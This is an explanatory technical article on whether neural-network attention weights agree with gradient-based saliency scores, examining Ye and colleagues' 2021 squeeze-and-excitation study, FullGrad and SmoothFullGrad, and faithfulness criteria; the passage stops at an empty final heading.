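# Comparing attention weights with saliency maps using Kendall rank correlation and cosine similarity

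## Attention weights, saliency maps and the question of agreement

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes from its input and uses to scale one feature, such as a word, a position in an image or the output of a filter. Unlike trained parameters, attention weights change from one input to the next. A saliency map is a set of importance scores that an analyst computes after a prediction, usually from the network's gradients, to explain that prediction. Both methods give each feature a number, which people read as a measure of how much that feature mattered.

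Since about 2019, researchers have compared attention weights with saliency scores for the same features by computing how well the two lists agree. The usual measures are the Kendall rank correlation, which compares the order of the features in the two lists, and the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists as vectors. The choice of measure matters a good deal. Ye, He and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, reported a rank correlation near 0.05 and a cosine similarity above 0.7 for most of their test images.

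### Softmax attention over tokens

Attention over words comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and had the network mix these vectors afresh for each word of the translation. A small sub-network computes a score e for every source word, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

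αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The mixture is then the sum of the word vectors, each multiplied by its weight α. No weight can be negative, and the division makes them sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the total is fixed, one token (a word or piece of a word) can gain weight only if others lose it. The average weight also shrinks as the text gets longer, and is 0.005 for any text of 200 tokens.

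The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, uses the same softmax. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) computed the scores differently, as scaled dot products of learned vectors, but the larger number of weights matters more for interpretation. Each attention layer in their model ran eight attention computations, or heads, in parallel, and each head had a weight for every pair of positions it connected. A word in a transformer therefore has no single attention weight until researchers choose how to combine heads and layers. The text classifiers in most of the early debate had only one attention layer, so researchers didn't have to make that choice.

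### The squeeze-and-excitation module

A convolutional image classifier slides small filters over the image. Each filter's output over all positions forms one feature map, or channel, and a layer may have hundreds of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced a module that computes one attention weight per channel. For a layer with C channels it works like this:

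1. Average each channel over all its positions. This is the "squeeze", and it leaves C numbers.
2. Pass the C numbers through two small layers. The first shrinks them to C/16 numbers (in the usual setting) and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. The second expands them back to C. With 256 channels, the path runs from 256 numbers to 16 and back to 256.
3. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), to each of the C results. Each now lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the gate of its channel.
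4. Multiply every position of a channel by that channel's gate.

The gates are s = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁ z)), where z contains the averages, σ is the sigmoid, and W₁ and W₂ are the trained weight matrices of the two layers.

The sigmoid transforms each score independently. The scores 2, 1 and 0 from the softmax example become gates of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.11. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid so that the module could emphasise many channels at once. If every gate is close to one, the module has almost no effect. Near the end of a 50-layer network, they found a module where most gates were close to one. In somewhat earlier modules, the gates differed clearly between image classes, such as goldfish and planes.

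The module cut that network's error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 23.30 to 22.28 per cent, with about 0.26 per cent more computation. Researchers still build on it. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) starts from the same computation and from a variant that replaces the two layers with a small one-dimensional convolution and keeps the sigmoid. It is still unclear why the gates help, and whether their sizes help anyone understand a prediction.

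### Gradients as importance scores

Saliency maps do not require an attention mechanism. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's coefficient is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The coefficients of that function are the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass computes all of them. The saliency map is the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest of the pixel's three absolute values.

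A gradient measures how the score would react if a feature changed. How much the feature contributes at its present value is another matter, and for that a common choice is gradient times input, the derivative multiplied by the feature's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with a one-line forecast of an investor's capital in ten years:

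C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose the investor puts 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient shows which investment would earn more from the next dollar, while gradient times input shows which one produced more of the capital. Attention weights that agree with one ranking must disagree with the other, so "agreement with saliency" is only well defined once the researcher names the saliency method.

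For text, the gradient for each word must also be reduced to a single score, because a network represents a word as a vector of numbers (an embedding) and the gradient is therefore a vector too. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe two ways to do this. One takes the length of the gradient vector, which they call sensitivity. The other takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding (gradient times input), and they reserve the word saliency for scores of this kind. Most of the literature calls both saliency.

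Signs also complicate the comparison. Gradient times input is negative for a feature that lowers the score, whereas attention weights are never negative. If the researcher keeps the signs, a word that counts strongly against the predicted class lands at the bottom of the saliency ranking, even though the prediction depends on it heavily. Taking absolute values moves that word to the top, but the ranking then no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

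The backward pass also computes gradients at the network's inner layers, so the same calculation can score channels as easily as pixels. Ye and colleagues used FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad, which are more elaborate versions of this approach that also include gradient terms for the network's biases.

### The popular reading, and why researchers test it

A popular view is that a network gives large attention weights to the features that matter. This view dates from the introduction of attention, when Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source word's vector for the next step of the translation. They plotted the weights to see which source words mattered for each French word, and the plots looked right. For "European Economic Area", for example, the large weights followed the reversed word order of the French phrase. In their closing paragraph, Hu and colleagues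 call the gates "feature importance values" and suggest using them to decide which parts of a network to remove.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that plots of attention became ubiquitous and people treated the patterns as explanations, though authors rarely stated that assumption outright. The habit persists in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper that describes importance as the typical meaning of an attention score while acknowledging a prolonged debate about it. Some evidence supports this reading. *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025), which studies robots that work out where they are from the objects around them, compared several explanation methods and found attention weights to be one of the two most effective. Removing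 a class of object from the scene tended to change performance more when that class had carried more attention.

The popular reading combines two claims. In computer vision, the claim is mainly that attention raises accuracy because the network concentrates on the important part of its input, which Ye and colleagues set out to check. In language research, the claim is that attention weights explain the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a negative film review with a large weight on the word "waste", which might tempt a reader to conclude that this word produced the verdict. The second claim could hold without the first, since gates might track importance quite well and still improve accuracy for some unrelated reason. Evidence of a correlation therefore bears more directly on the second claim.

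Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients. Bastings and Filippova give a reason why attention weights and saliency maps might disagree. A saliency method typically covers the whole path from the input words to the output, while an attention weight applies at one point on that path. By that point, the vector at the position of "waste" may already contain information from the words around it, so a large weight on the vector is not necessarily a large weight on the word.

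They also ask why anyone who trusts gradients as the standard would use attention at all. That is hard to answer for a developer who only wants to know which inputs mattered. The comparison is still useful because people continue to read attention weights as importance, and it can show how wrong they are likely to be. Jain and Wallace, however, decline to treat gradients as ground truth.

### Faithfulness

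Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Attention plots that match human intuition, like the ones for French word order, are mainly evidence of plausibility. Although attention weights are part of the computation, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified like any other.

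They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it is always possible to find inputs where it fails. This approach suits a test that produces a score, but it sets no threshold for passing. Jain and Wallace concede that how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

There is also no agreed way to measure faithfulness directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria test the words that an explanation picks out as important. Sufficiency is high if the prediction holds when only those words remain, and comprehensiveness is high if the prediction changes sharply when they are removed. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful",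 and either is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that picks out only "awful" does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "dreadful" is still there after "awful" is deleted. Comparing attention with saliency avoids the choice between such criteria, but it only measures how far two explanations agree, which is evidence about faithfulness to the extent that the saliency scores are themselves faithful.

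### The test in four steps

The comparison has the same outline for words and for channels.

1. Extract the attention weights. The researcher runs the trained network on one input and records the weights it computes: one per token in Jain and Wallace's classifiers, one gate per channel in the network of Ye and colleagues.

2. Compute saliency scores for the same features and the same prediction. Jain and Wallace take the absolute derivative of the output with respect to each word's entry in the input. That entry equals one, so the result is also the absolute value of gradient times input. They hold the attention weights fixed while differentiating, so the gradient leaves out any effect a word has by shifting the weights themselves.

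3. Put both sets of numbers into vectors of equal length, with the features in the same order. For a text classifier with one attention layer this is trivial. For channels it takes a decision, because a gate is one number while its channel may have 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, each with its own gradient. Somebody has to reduce those to one score per channel. In a plain sum, large positive and negative values can cancel, and a busy channel then looks unimportant.

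4. Reduce the pair of vectors to one number, and repeat for every test input to get a distribution. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. Cosine similarity does use the sizes, although multiplying a whole vector by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's tau, and Ye and colleagues computed both measures on 10,000 test images.

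## The 2021 experiment on an image classifier

In a paper posted in June 2021, Ye and colleagues tested the focusing explanation of attention on a convolutional network with squeeze-and-excitation modules and concluded that it was wrong. They proposed instead that the gain comes from multiplying feature maps, regardless of what the gates emphasise.

### Gates against FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad

The experiment used each gate as the importance score of its channel and compared the gates with FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad scores for each image. For most of the 10,000 test images, the Kendall rank correlation was about 0.05 and the cosine similarity was above 0.7.

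Ye and colleagues concluded that attention weights and importance have only a "weak consistency". The rank correlation fits that description, since unrelated rankings would give a value around zero. The cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't obviously fit, because they state that a larger score means more consistency on either measure, and 0.7 is large on a scale that ends at 1. They never explain why it counts as weak. They could have argued that unrelated lists of positive numbers often have a cosine that high, but they didn't compute the baseline needed to show this, so their conclusion depends on the rank correlation alone.

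For the Kendall measure, Ye and colleagues confusingly cite a paper by Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier about Kendall tau distances, which are small when two rankings agree. If 0.05 were a distance on a scale from 0 to 1, it would mean almost perfect agreement, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues concluded. They must mean a correlation, because they treat larger scores as more consistent.

The comparison also omits several details that a reader would need in order to repeat it or judge how far it generalises:

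- **The dataset.** MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) both have 10,000 test images, and Ye and colleagues use both elsewhere in the paper, so the number of images doesn't settle the matter.
- **The architecture and the layer.** The layer could matter a lot. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, the average gates in an early module were very similar across image classes, unlike those in later modules. Where most gates are close to one, a ranking of channels would rest on tiny differences.
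- **The step from map to channel.** FullGrad normally produces a map over image positions, and Ye and colleagues don't explain how they turned it into one score per channel.
- **Ties.** Several channels may have a saliency score of exactly zero for a given image, and versions of Kendall's measure differ in how they count tied pairs.
- **A chance baseline.** Shuffling the gates among the channels and recomputing both measures would have shown what unrelated scores look like in this network.

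### Replacing multiplication with addition

To find which part of the module produces the gain, Ye and colleagues then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes. They kept the squeeze-and-excitation module but had the network add the gates to the feature maps instead of multiplying by them. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and includes a later experiment with a training method called mixup.

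| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.61 | 79.57 |
| With attention (multiplication) | 99.03 | 80.40 |
| With addition instead | 98.69 | 79.66 |
| Plain, trained with mixup | 99.02 | 80.34 |
| With attention, trained with mixup | 99.09 | 80.45 |

Addition lost most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, attention improved on the plain network by 0.83 points and the additive version by only 0.09.

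The differences are small, with multiplication and addition separated by 34 test images out of 10,000 on MNIST and 74 on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues give one accuracy per network and no error bars, although retraining the same small network from different random starting weights can easily move its CIFAR-10 accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The identical accuracies suggest that the ablation used the same small networks as the mixup experiment, which had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by one fully connected layer.

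The CIFAR-10 figures are also inconsistent, by about as much as the effects Ye and colleagues are trying to explain. Their text on mixup gives 79.89 for the attention network and 79.64 for attention with mixup, while their table gives 80.40 and 80.45. If 79.89 is correct, attention gained only 0.32 points over the plain network.

### The smoothness explanation

A gate and the channel it scales both depend on the input image, so their product contains terms in which input values multiply each other. Ye and colleagues call this high-order non-linearity and argue that it regularises the network, meaning that it discourages erratic behaviour that fits the training images but fails on new ones. They support this argument with experiments rather than a derivation.

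In one experiment, they drew an ellipse through three test images in the space of all possible images. Most points on the ellipse are blends of the three. They plotted each network's final outputs along the ellipse. The plain networks' curves were disordered between the real images, while the attention networks' curves were smooth and almost straight.

The experiment also measured sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, in two ways. Attention networks scored lower on both measures for all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, one score fell from 17,347 to 12,408 and the other from 974 to 236. These differences are much larger than those in accuracy. However, the sensitivity comparison covers only networks with and without attention, not the additive version, so it can't show that multiplication, rather than some other part of the module, lowered the scores.

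Mixup trains a network on blended pairs of images with labels blended in the same proportions, such as 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog. This encourages the network's outputs to change smoothly between examples. Mixup helped the plain network about as much as attention did, but added almost nothing to a network that already had attention. Ye and colleagues infer that attention has a similar regularising effect. That is possible, but a network with three convolutional layers may have little room to improve, in which case using any two useful methods together would help little more than using one.

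In their last experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the attention module. A residual network (ResNet) is built from blocks that compute F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F(x) is the output of its convolutional layers. They changed the sum to a product, F(x) × x, and called the result FMMNet. It beat the ResNet on all four datasets, by 0.13 points on CIFAR-10, 0.57 on CIFAR-100, 0.05 on STL-10 and 0.27 on TinyImageNet. The STL-10 gain is four images out of 8,000. Networks with more than seven of these blocks had exploding gradients, meaning the training signal grew out of control.

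### Whether the explanation needs the correlation

The explanation has two parts, that multiplication helps and that focusing on important features does not. The first part doesn't depend on the correlation result. Multiplication could make a network smoother even if the gates followed importance perfectly, and FMMNet tested multiplication without any gates to correlate.

The ablation can't separate the two explanations. Multiplying a channel by a gate near zero silences the channel, while adding the same gate barely changes it. Addition therefore removes the network's means of suppressing unimportant channels, so accuracy should also drop if the focusing explanation is right. Even FMMNet can be read this way, since F(x) could act as a weight on x at each position. The only remaining evidence against focusing is the rank correlation of 0.05, which comes from the part of the paper with the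 most missing details.

### Multiplication in other networks

Results from other networks are mixed. *GCNet* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison on a larger scale two years earlier and found the opposite. It used a 50-layer ResNet with modules that summarise the whole image in one number per channel, and the network either multiplied its features by these numbers or added the numbers to them. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, average precision was 37.2 without the modules, 38.2 with multiplication and 39.1 with addition. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.88, 77.26 and 77.40 per cent respectively.

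Differences in the kind of addition may explain some of this disagreement. In the module that Cao and colleagues recommend, the added numbers don't pass through a sigmoid, so they can be negative or large. If Ye and colleagues kept the sigmoid in their additive version, it could only raise each channel by between 0 and 1, which is a much weaker intervention. Still, the COCO result strongly suggests that such modules don't need multiplication to work.

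Multiplication alone is also not enough. In one ablation in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, the network still multiplied each channel by its gate but computed the gates with a ReLU instead of a sigmoid. The error rate on ImageNet rose to 23.47 per cent, slightly higher than with no module.

The best support for multiplication in general comes from Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Rewrite the Stars*. They built a simple image classifier whose blocks have two branches, and combined the branches by either multiplying or adding them element by element. Multiplication was more accurate at every size they tried. With 12 blocks, the difference on ImageNet was 6.5 points for the narrowest network and 3.6 for the widest. When they removed the activation functions, which normally supply a network's non-linearity, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 32.4 per cent with addition, but only from 71.7 to 70.5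 per cent with multiplication. The products were evidently supplying non-linearity themselves.

Their explanation is that multiplying two weighted sums of the same d inputs produces a term for every pair of inputs, about d²/2 in total, or roughly 8,000 for 128 inputs. However, Ma and colleagues treat the squeeze-and-excitation module as a special case, because one of its two branches is the unchanged input. They count only about 2d terms for such products, or 256, although they argue that the effect can build up over many layers. Their experiment is good evidence that multiplication can help a network, but much weaker evidence about gates.

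Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported a further result that fits poorly with both explanations. In *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, they found that the gates in trained networks barely change from one image to the next. Each channel's gate settles on its own nearly constant value, often within the first third of training. They then trained networks with gates that were the same for every image, by feeding the module a learned vector instead of the image's channel averages. Multiplying a channel by 0.5 is the same as halving the filter's weights and bias, so a constant gate can be absorbed into the filter after training and the attention module removed.

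On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer ResNet reached 74.32 per cent accuracy on its own, 75.29 with ordinary squeeze-and-excitation modules and 75.36 with constant gates. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment at least three times. In object detection, a 101-layer network scored 39.0 on its own, 40.5 with ordinary gates and 40.2 with constant gates.

Constant gates can't focus on what matters in a particular image. They also don't create the high-order terms that Ye and colleagues rely on, because only one of the two factors depends on the image. Whatever makes them useful must therefore happen during training. Ordinary gates might still help for a different reason, since equal accuracy doesn't prove a shared mechanism. But near-constant gates would make the low rank correlation less surprising, because gates that rank the channels almost the same way for every image can't follow changes in importance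 between images.

It is unclear how widely this holds. Huang and colleagues report near-constant values for channel attention in several architectures and tasks, but not for spatial attention, which weights positions in the image. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* reports class-specific gates in its later modules, which also seems to conflict with near-constant channel attention. Without knowing which layer Ye and colleagues used, we cannot tell whether their gates varied much between images.

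### The journal version

A later version of the study, *Toward understanding the effectiveness of attention mechanism* by Ye, He and colleagues, appeared in *AIP Advances* in March 2023. Its abstract still includes the claims that the consistency is weak and that multiplication is crucial. It adds that networks with attention are more robust to noise, and it no longer mentions FMMNet. There doesn't appear to be a published replication of the comparison between gates and saliency scores.

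## How FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad score importance

A rank correlation near 0.05 is evidence against the gates only if the saliency scores are reliable. Ye and colleagues computed those scores with FullGrad and a variant called SmoothFullGrad. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) introduced FullGrad for image classifiers. FullGrad starts by splitting a network's output exactly into contributions from the input and from the biases, the trained constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. The final saliency map only approximates that split, and it has no scores for channels.

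### Splitting the output into contributions

In a network with ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying the input by any positive k multiplies the output by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so gradient times input, summed over all input features, equals the output exactly.

Biases spoil this, because they stay the same when the inputs double. Srinivas and Fleuret get round the problem by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that equals one. If the extra inputs grow along with the real ones, the output again grows in proportion, and the same argument gives

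f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ·∂f/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢ·∂f/∂bᵢ

The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over every bias in every layer. Srinivas and Fleuret call the terms of the second sum bias-gradients, although each one is a bias multiplied by its gradient.

A small network with two inputs shows the arithmetic:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 2) + 0.5

At the point (1, 1), the first ReLU receives 3 and passes it on. The second receives −1 and outputs zero. The network's output is therefore 2 × 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 6.5, and it splits up like this:

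| Term | Value | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Input x₂ | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Bias in the first ReLU | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bias in the second ReLU | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6.5 |

The inputs contribute 4 and the biases 2.5, so gradient times input alone would leave more than a third of the output unexplained.

Real image classifiers also contain other constants, such as the stored average that batch normalisation subtracts from each channel. Srinivas and Fleuret count these constants as implicit biases and found that they were often much larger than the explicit biases, so software that leaves them out could miss most of the second sum.

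Activation functions other than ReLU also produce implicit biases. The method replaces the function with its tangent line at the current value and adds the line's intercept to the sum. For instance, at an input of 2, a sigmoid outputs 0.88 and has a slope of 0.105. The slope accounts for 2 × 0.105 = 0.21 of the output, and the intercept accounts for the other 0.67.

### Completeness and weak dependence

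Srinivas and Fleuret wanted importance scores with two properties, completeness and weak dependence. Completeness means that the network's output can be recovered from the scores and the input. Many authors use a stricter version, in which the scores must add up to the output. Weak dependence applies to piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks. It means that the scores stay constant as the input moves within one linear region, where no ReLU switches on or off.

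The gradients and bias-gradients together have both properties. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) in the example raises the output from 6.5 to 12.5 without switching either ReLU on or off. The gradient stays at 6 and −2, and the bias-gradients stay at 2, 0 and 0.5, so the sum is 6 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 2.5 = 12.5, which matches the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that an ordinary saliency map, which has one score per input, cannot in general satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Within one linear region, a network with D inputs is a linear function with D weights and one constant, so it takes D + 1 numbers to describe. Under weak dependence, the map can depend only on those numbers, but it has only D scores, so two different functions must share the same map. Completeness would then require the same map and input to give two different outputs, which is impossible. For example, the network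 in the table equals 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2.5 near (1, 1). The function 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 10 has the same gradient, so its gradient map is identical.

The counting argument also needs the map to vary continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise, D real numbers can encode D + 1 real numbers by interleaving their digits, though no practical saliency method does this.

Methods that satisfy completeness can give counterintuitive scores. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, often all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies each component of the average by the change in that component of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 at (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The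 ranking flips even though the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points.

The full set of gradients avoids the impossibility result by also scoring the biases, but those scores aren't always what a reader wants. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit and the outer bias gets all of it. This is arithmetically correct but less helpful to someone who wants to know which part of an image mattered.

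### From the decomposition to a saliency map

A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every image position. Its bias-gradient therefore has one value per position and forms a small map, which shows where in the image that bias affected the output. FullGrad combines these maps, one for each channel of each convolutional layer, with the gradient-times-input map:

S(x) = ψ(∇f(x) ⊙ x) + Σ over layers Σ over channels ψ(bias-gradient map)

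The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and ψ stands for the first three of these steps:

1. Take absolute values. This discards the sign.
2. Rescale the values linearly to lie between 0 and 1. This discards the scale. A map that peaks at 0.001 and one that peaks at 10 both end up with a peak of 1.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with blends of their neighbours. A deep layer's map is coarse, and the enlarged version is just as coarse but has many more values, so its total changes.
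4. Add up the maps over all channels and layers. After this step, nobody can tell which channel or layer a score came from.

The values in the final FullGrad map no longer sum exactly to the network's output. They would if FullGrad left out ψ and included the biases of the fully connected layers, but those layers have no image positions, so FullGrad leaves their biases out of the map. The map also loses weak dependence, because its first term multiplies the gradient by the input.

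The rescaling also changes the balance between layers. A layer with 512 channels can add up to 512 to a single pixel's score, while the input term can add only a few units, however large its real contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret chose this rule because it produced the sharpest maps in their experiments, and they describe the result as approximate. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that they hadn't discussed the absolute value and other post-processing choices in enough detail (NeurIPS, 2019). In the final paper, they devote a section to these choices and recommend picking ψ to suit the application and the evaluation metric.

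Despite its name, FullGrad-CAM comes from Grad-CAM and is unrelated to FullGrad's decomposition. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer by its average gradient. FullGrad-CAM, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, skips the averaging and has no bias terms.

### SmoothFullGrad

The smoothing in SmoothFullGrad comes from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with changes to the image that are too small to matter. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel while adding a tiny amount of noise to an image. The derivatives changed considerably, even though the image looked the same to a person and the network kept classifying it correctly.

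SmoothGrad therefore makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the resulting saliency maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n)·Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, and they acknowledged that the maps might look sharper for some other reason. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces much of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples.

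The averaging works with any gradient-based method, and SmoothFullGrad applies it to FullGrad. SmoothFullGrad comes from *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019), a code repository from Srinivas and Fleuret's research institute, Idiap, rather than from their paper. Idiap describes it as combining noise-averaged gradient maps from each layer with the bias terms, and warns that it has no completeness property.

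A one-input example shows why. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and x = 1.5, so the output is 0.5. The exact contributions are 1.5 from the input and −1 from the bias. Two noisy copies of the input, at 0.5 and 2.5, have gradients of 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. Multiplying this average by the original input and bias gives 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, half the true output. Averaging the copies' full decompositions doesn't recover the true output either, because they add up to the copies' average output, 0.75.

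The loss of completeness probably matters little for a comparison with gates, since ordinary FullGrad maps have lost the exact sum anyway. The bias terms that the two methods share are a bigger concern. Ye and colleagues got similar results with both methods, but any weakness in scoring features by their biases would affect both in the same way, so the second result adds little independent support.

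### Getting one score per channel

A finished FullGrad map has one score per pixel. To get channel scores to compare with the gates, the researcher has to take the bias-gradient maps before the final sum and decide how to reduce each map to one number.

The simplest option is to add up the signed values over all positions. That gives the channel's exact term in the decomposition, its bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. The other options apply some of FullGrad's post-processing first. Here is what happens to three invented channels with four positions each:

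| Channel | Bias-gradients | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Rescaled per channel, then summed | Rescaled per layer, then summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| C | 5, −5, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Channel C ranks last on the signed sum and first on every other score. Rescaling each channel separately makes channels A and B tie, even though A's values are 100 times larger. The score then mostly measures how widely a channel's bias-gradients spread over the image, so a channel with many moderately high values scores higher than one with a single sharp peak.

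Srinivas and Fleuret's formula rescales each channel separately. Software could instead rescale all of a layer's channels together, using the largest value in the layer, which would preserve the differences between channels. The two versions can produce similar-looking pictures but very different channel rankings, so a study that takes channel scores after this step needs to report which version its code uses.

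A more basic problem is that a bias-gradient measures the contribution of a channel's bias, whereas a gate multiplies everything in the channel. A channel with zero bias scores zero even if the prediction depends completely on that channel. The bias is also the same for every image, so a channel with a large bias tends to score high across the test set.

One alternative is to multiply the channel's own values by their gradients and add up the products, which is gradient times input applied at an inner layer. FullGrad+ adds such terms for every layer to the usual FullGrad map. Scores of this kind are a better match for gates, but they aren't FullGrad scores. Ye and colleagues don't explain which quantity they used, and a rank correlation of 0.05 would mean something different in each case. If it came from bias-gradients, it might only show that gates don't follow the sizes of the biases.

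### What a gate does to the exact sum

The decomposition relies on the network being linear around each input. A gate breaks this because it multiplies a channel value u by a gate value s, and both depend on the image. By the product rule, the gradient of su has one part from changes in u and another from changes in s. If the contributions to u add up to u, and those to s add up to s, the contributions to su add up to s·u + u·s = 2su, twice the right amount.

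With a gate s of 0.8 and a channel value u of 5, the product is 4 but the contributions total 8. Adding an implicit bias of −su, here −4, brings the total back to 4. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that this doubling occurs for products in general. In practice the total may not be exactly double, because the sigmoid that computes the gate also has an implicit bias, and if the software ignores it, the contributions to s add up to less than s. Idiap's code checks completeness automatically when a user loads a network, and a network with gates should fail that check unless someone has added the corrections.

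The correction belongs to the gate as much as to the channel, so it doesn't fit naturally in a list of channel scores. If the researcher assigns it to the channel, the channel's score includes the gate as a factor, and some agreement between scores and gates follows automatically.

Mehri and colleagues avoid the correction by treating one factor as a constant during the backward pass. With the gate fixed at 0.8, the product is 0.8u, and its contributions add up to 4 as they should. However, a feature's score then doesn't include its effect on the gate. Jain and Wallace likewise held the attention weights fixed in their text classifiers.

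Mehri and colleagues tested their approach on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In seven models, six of them large, the contributions from ordinary FullGrad differed from the output by 11.0 on average, and the corrected version had an error of 0.0. The zero error only confirms that the correction does what the proof requires. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method that satisfies completeness passes this kind of test trivially.

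Their ablation is more informative. They hid image patches in order of importance and measured how much the model's predictions suffered, so a higher score meant the method had found patches that mattered. On one of the models, the fully corrected FullGrad+ scored 71.7. The score fell to 67.0 without the correction for gates in the feed-forward layers, and to 49.9 without the correction for layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation. The feed-forward gates multiply two branches of the network and are the closest match to squeeze-and-excitation, so the doubling may do only moderate damage in a gated convolutional network, though nobody seems to have measured it there.

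In the same ablation, leaving out the bias terms only lowered the score from 71.7 to 71.5. This suggests that the bias terms, which are the only part of FullGrad that could supply channel scores, carry little information that the other terms lack. It doesn't prove that biases are unimportant in FullGrad itself, because FullGrad+ has gradient-times-input terms from every layer that can make up for the missing biases.

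### How well FullGrad finds important pixels

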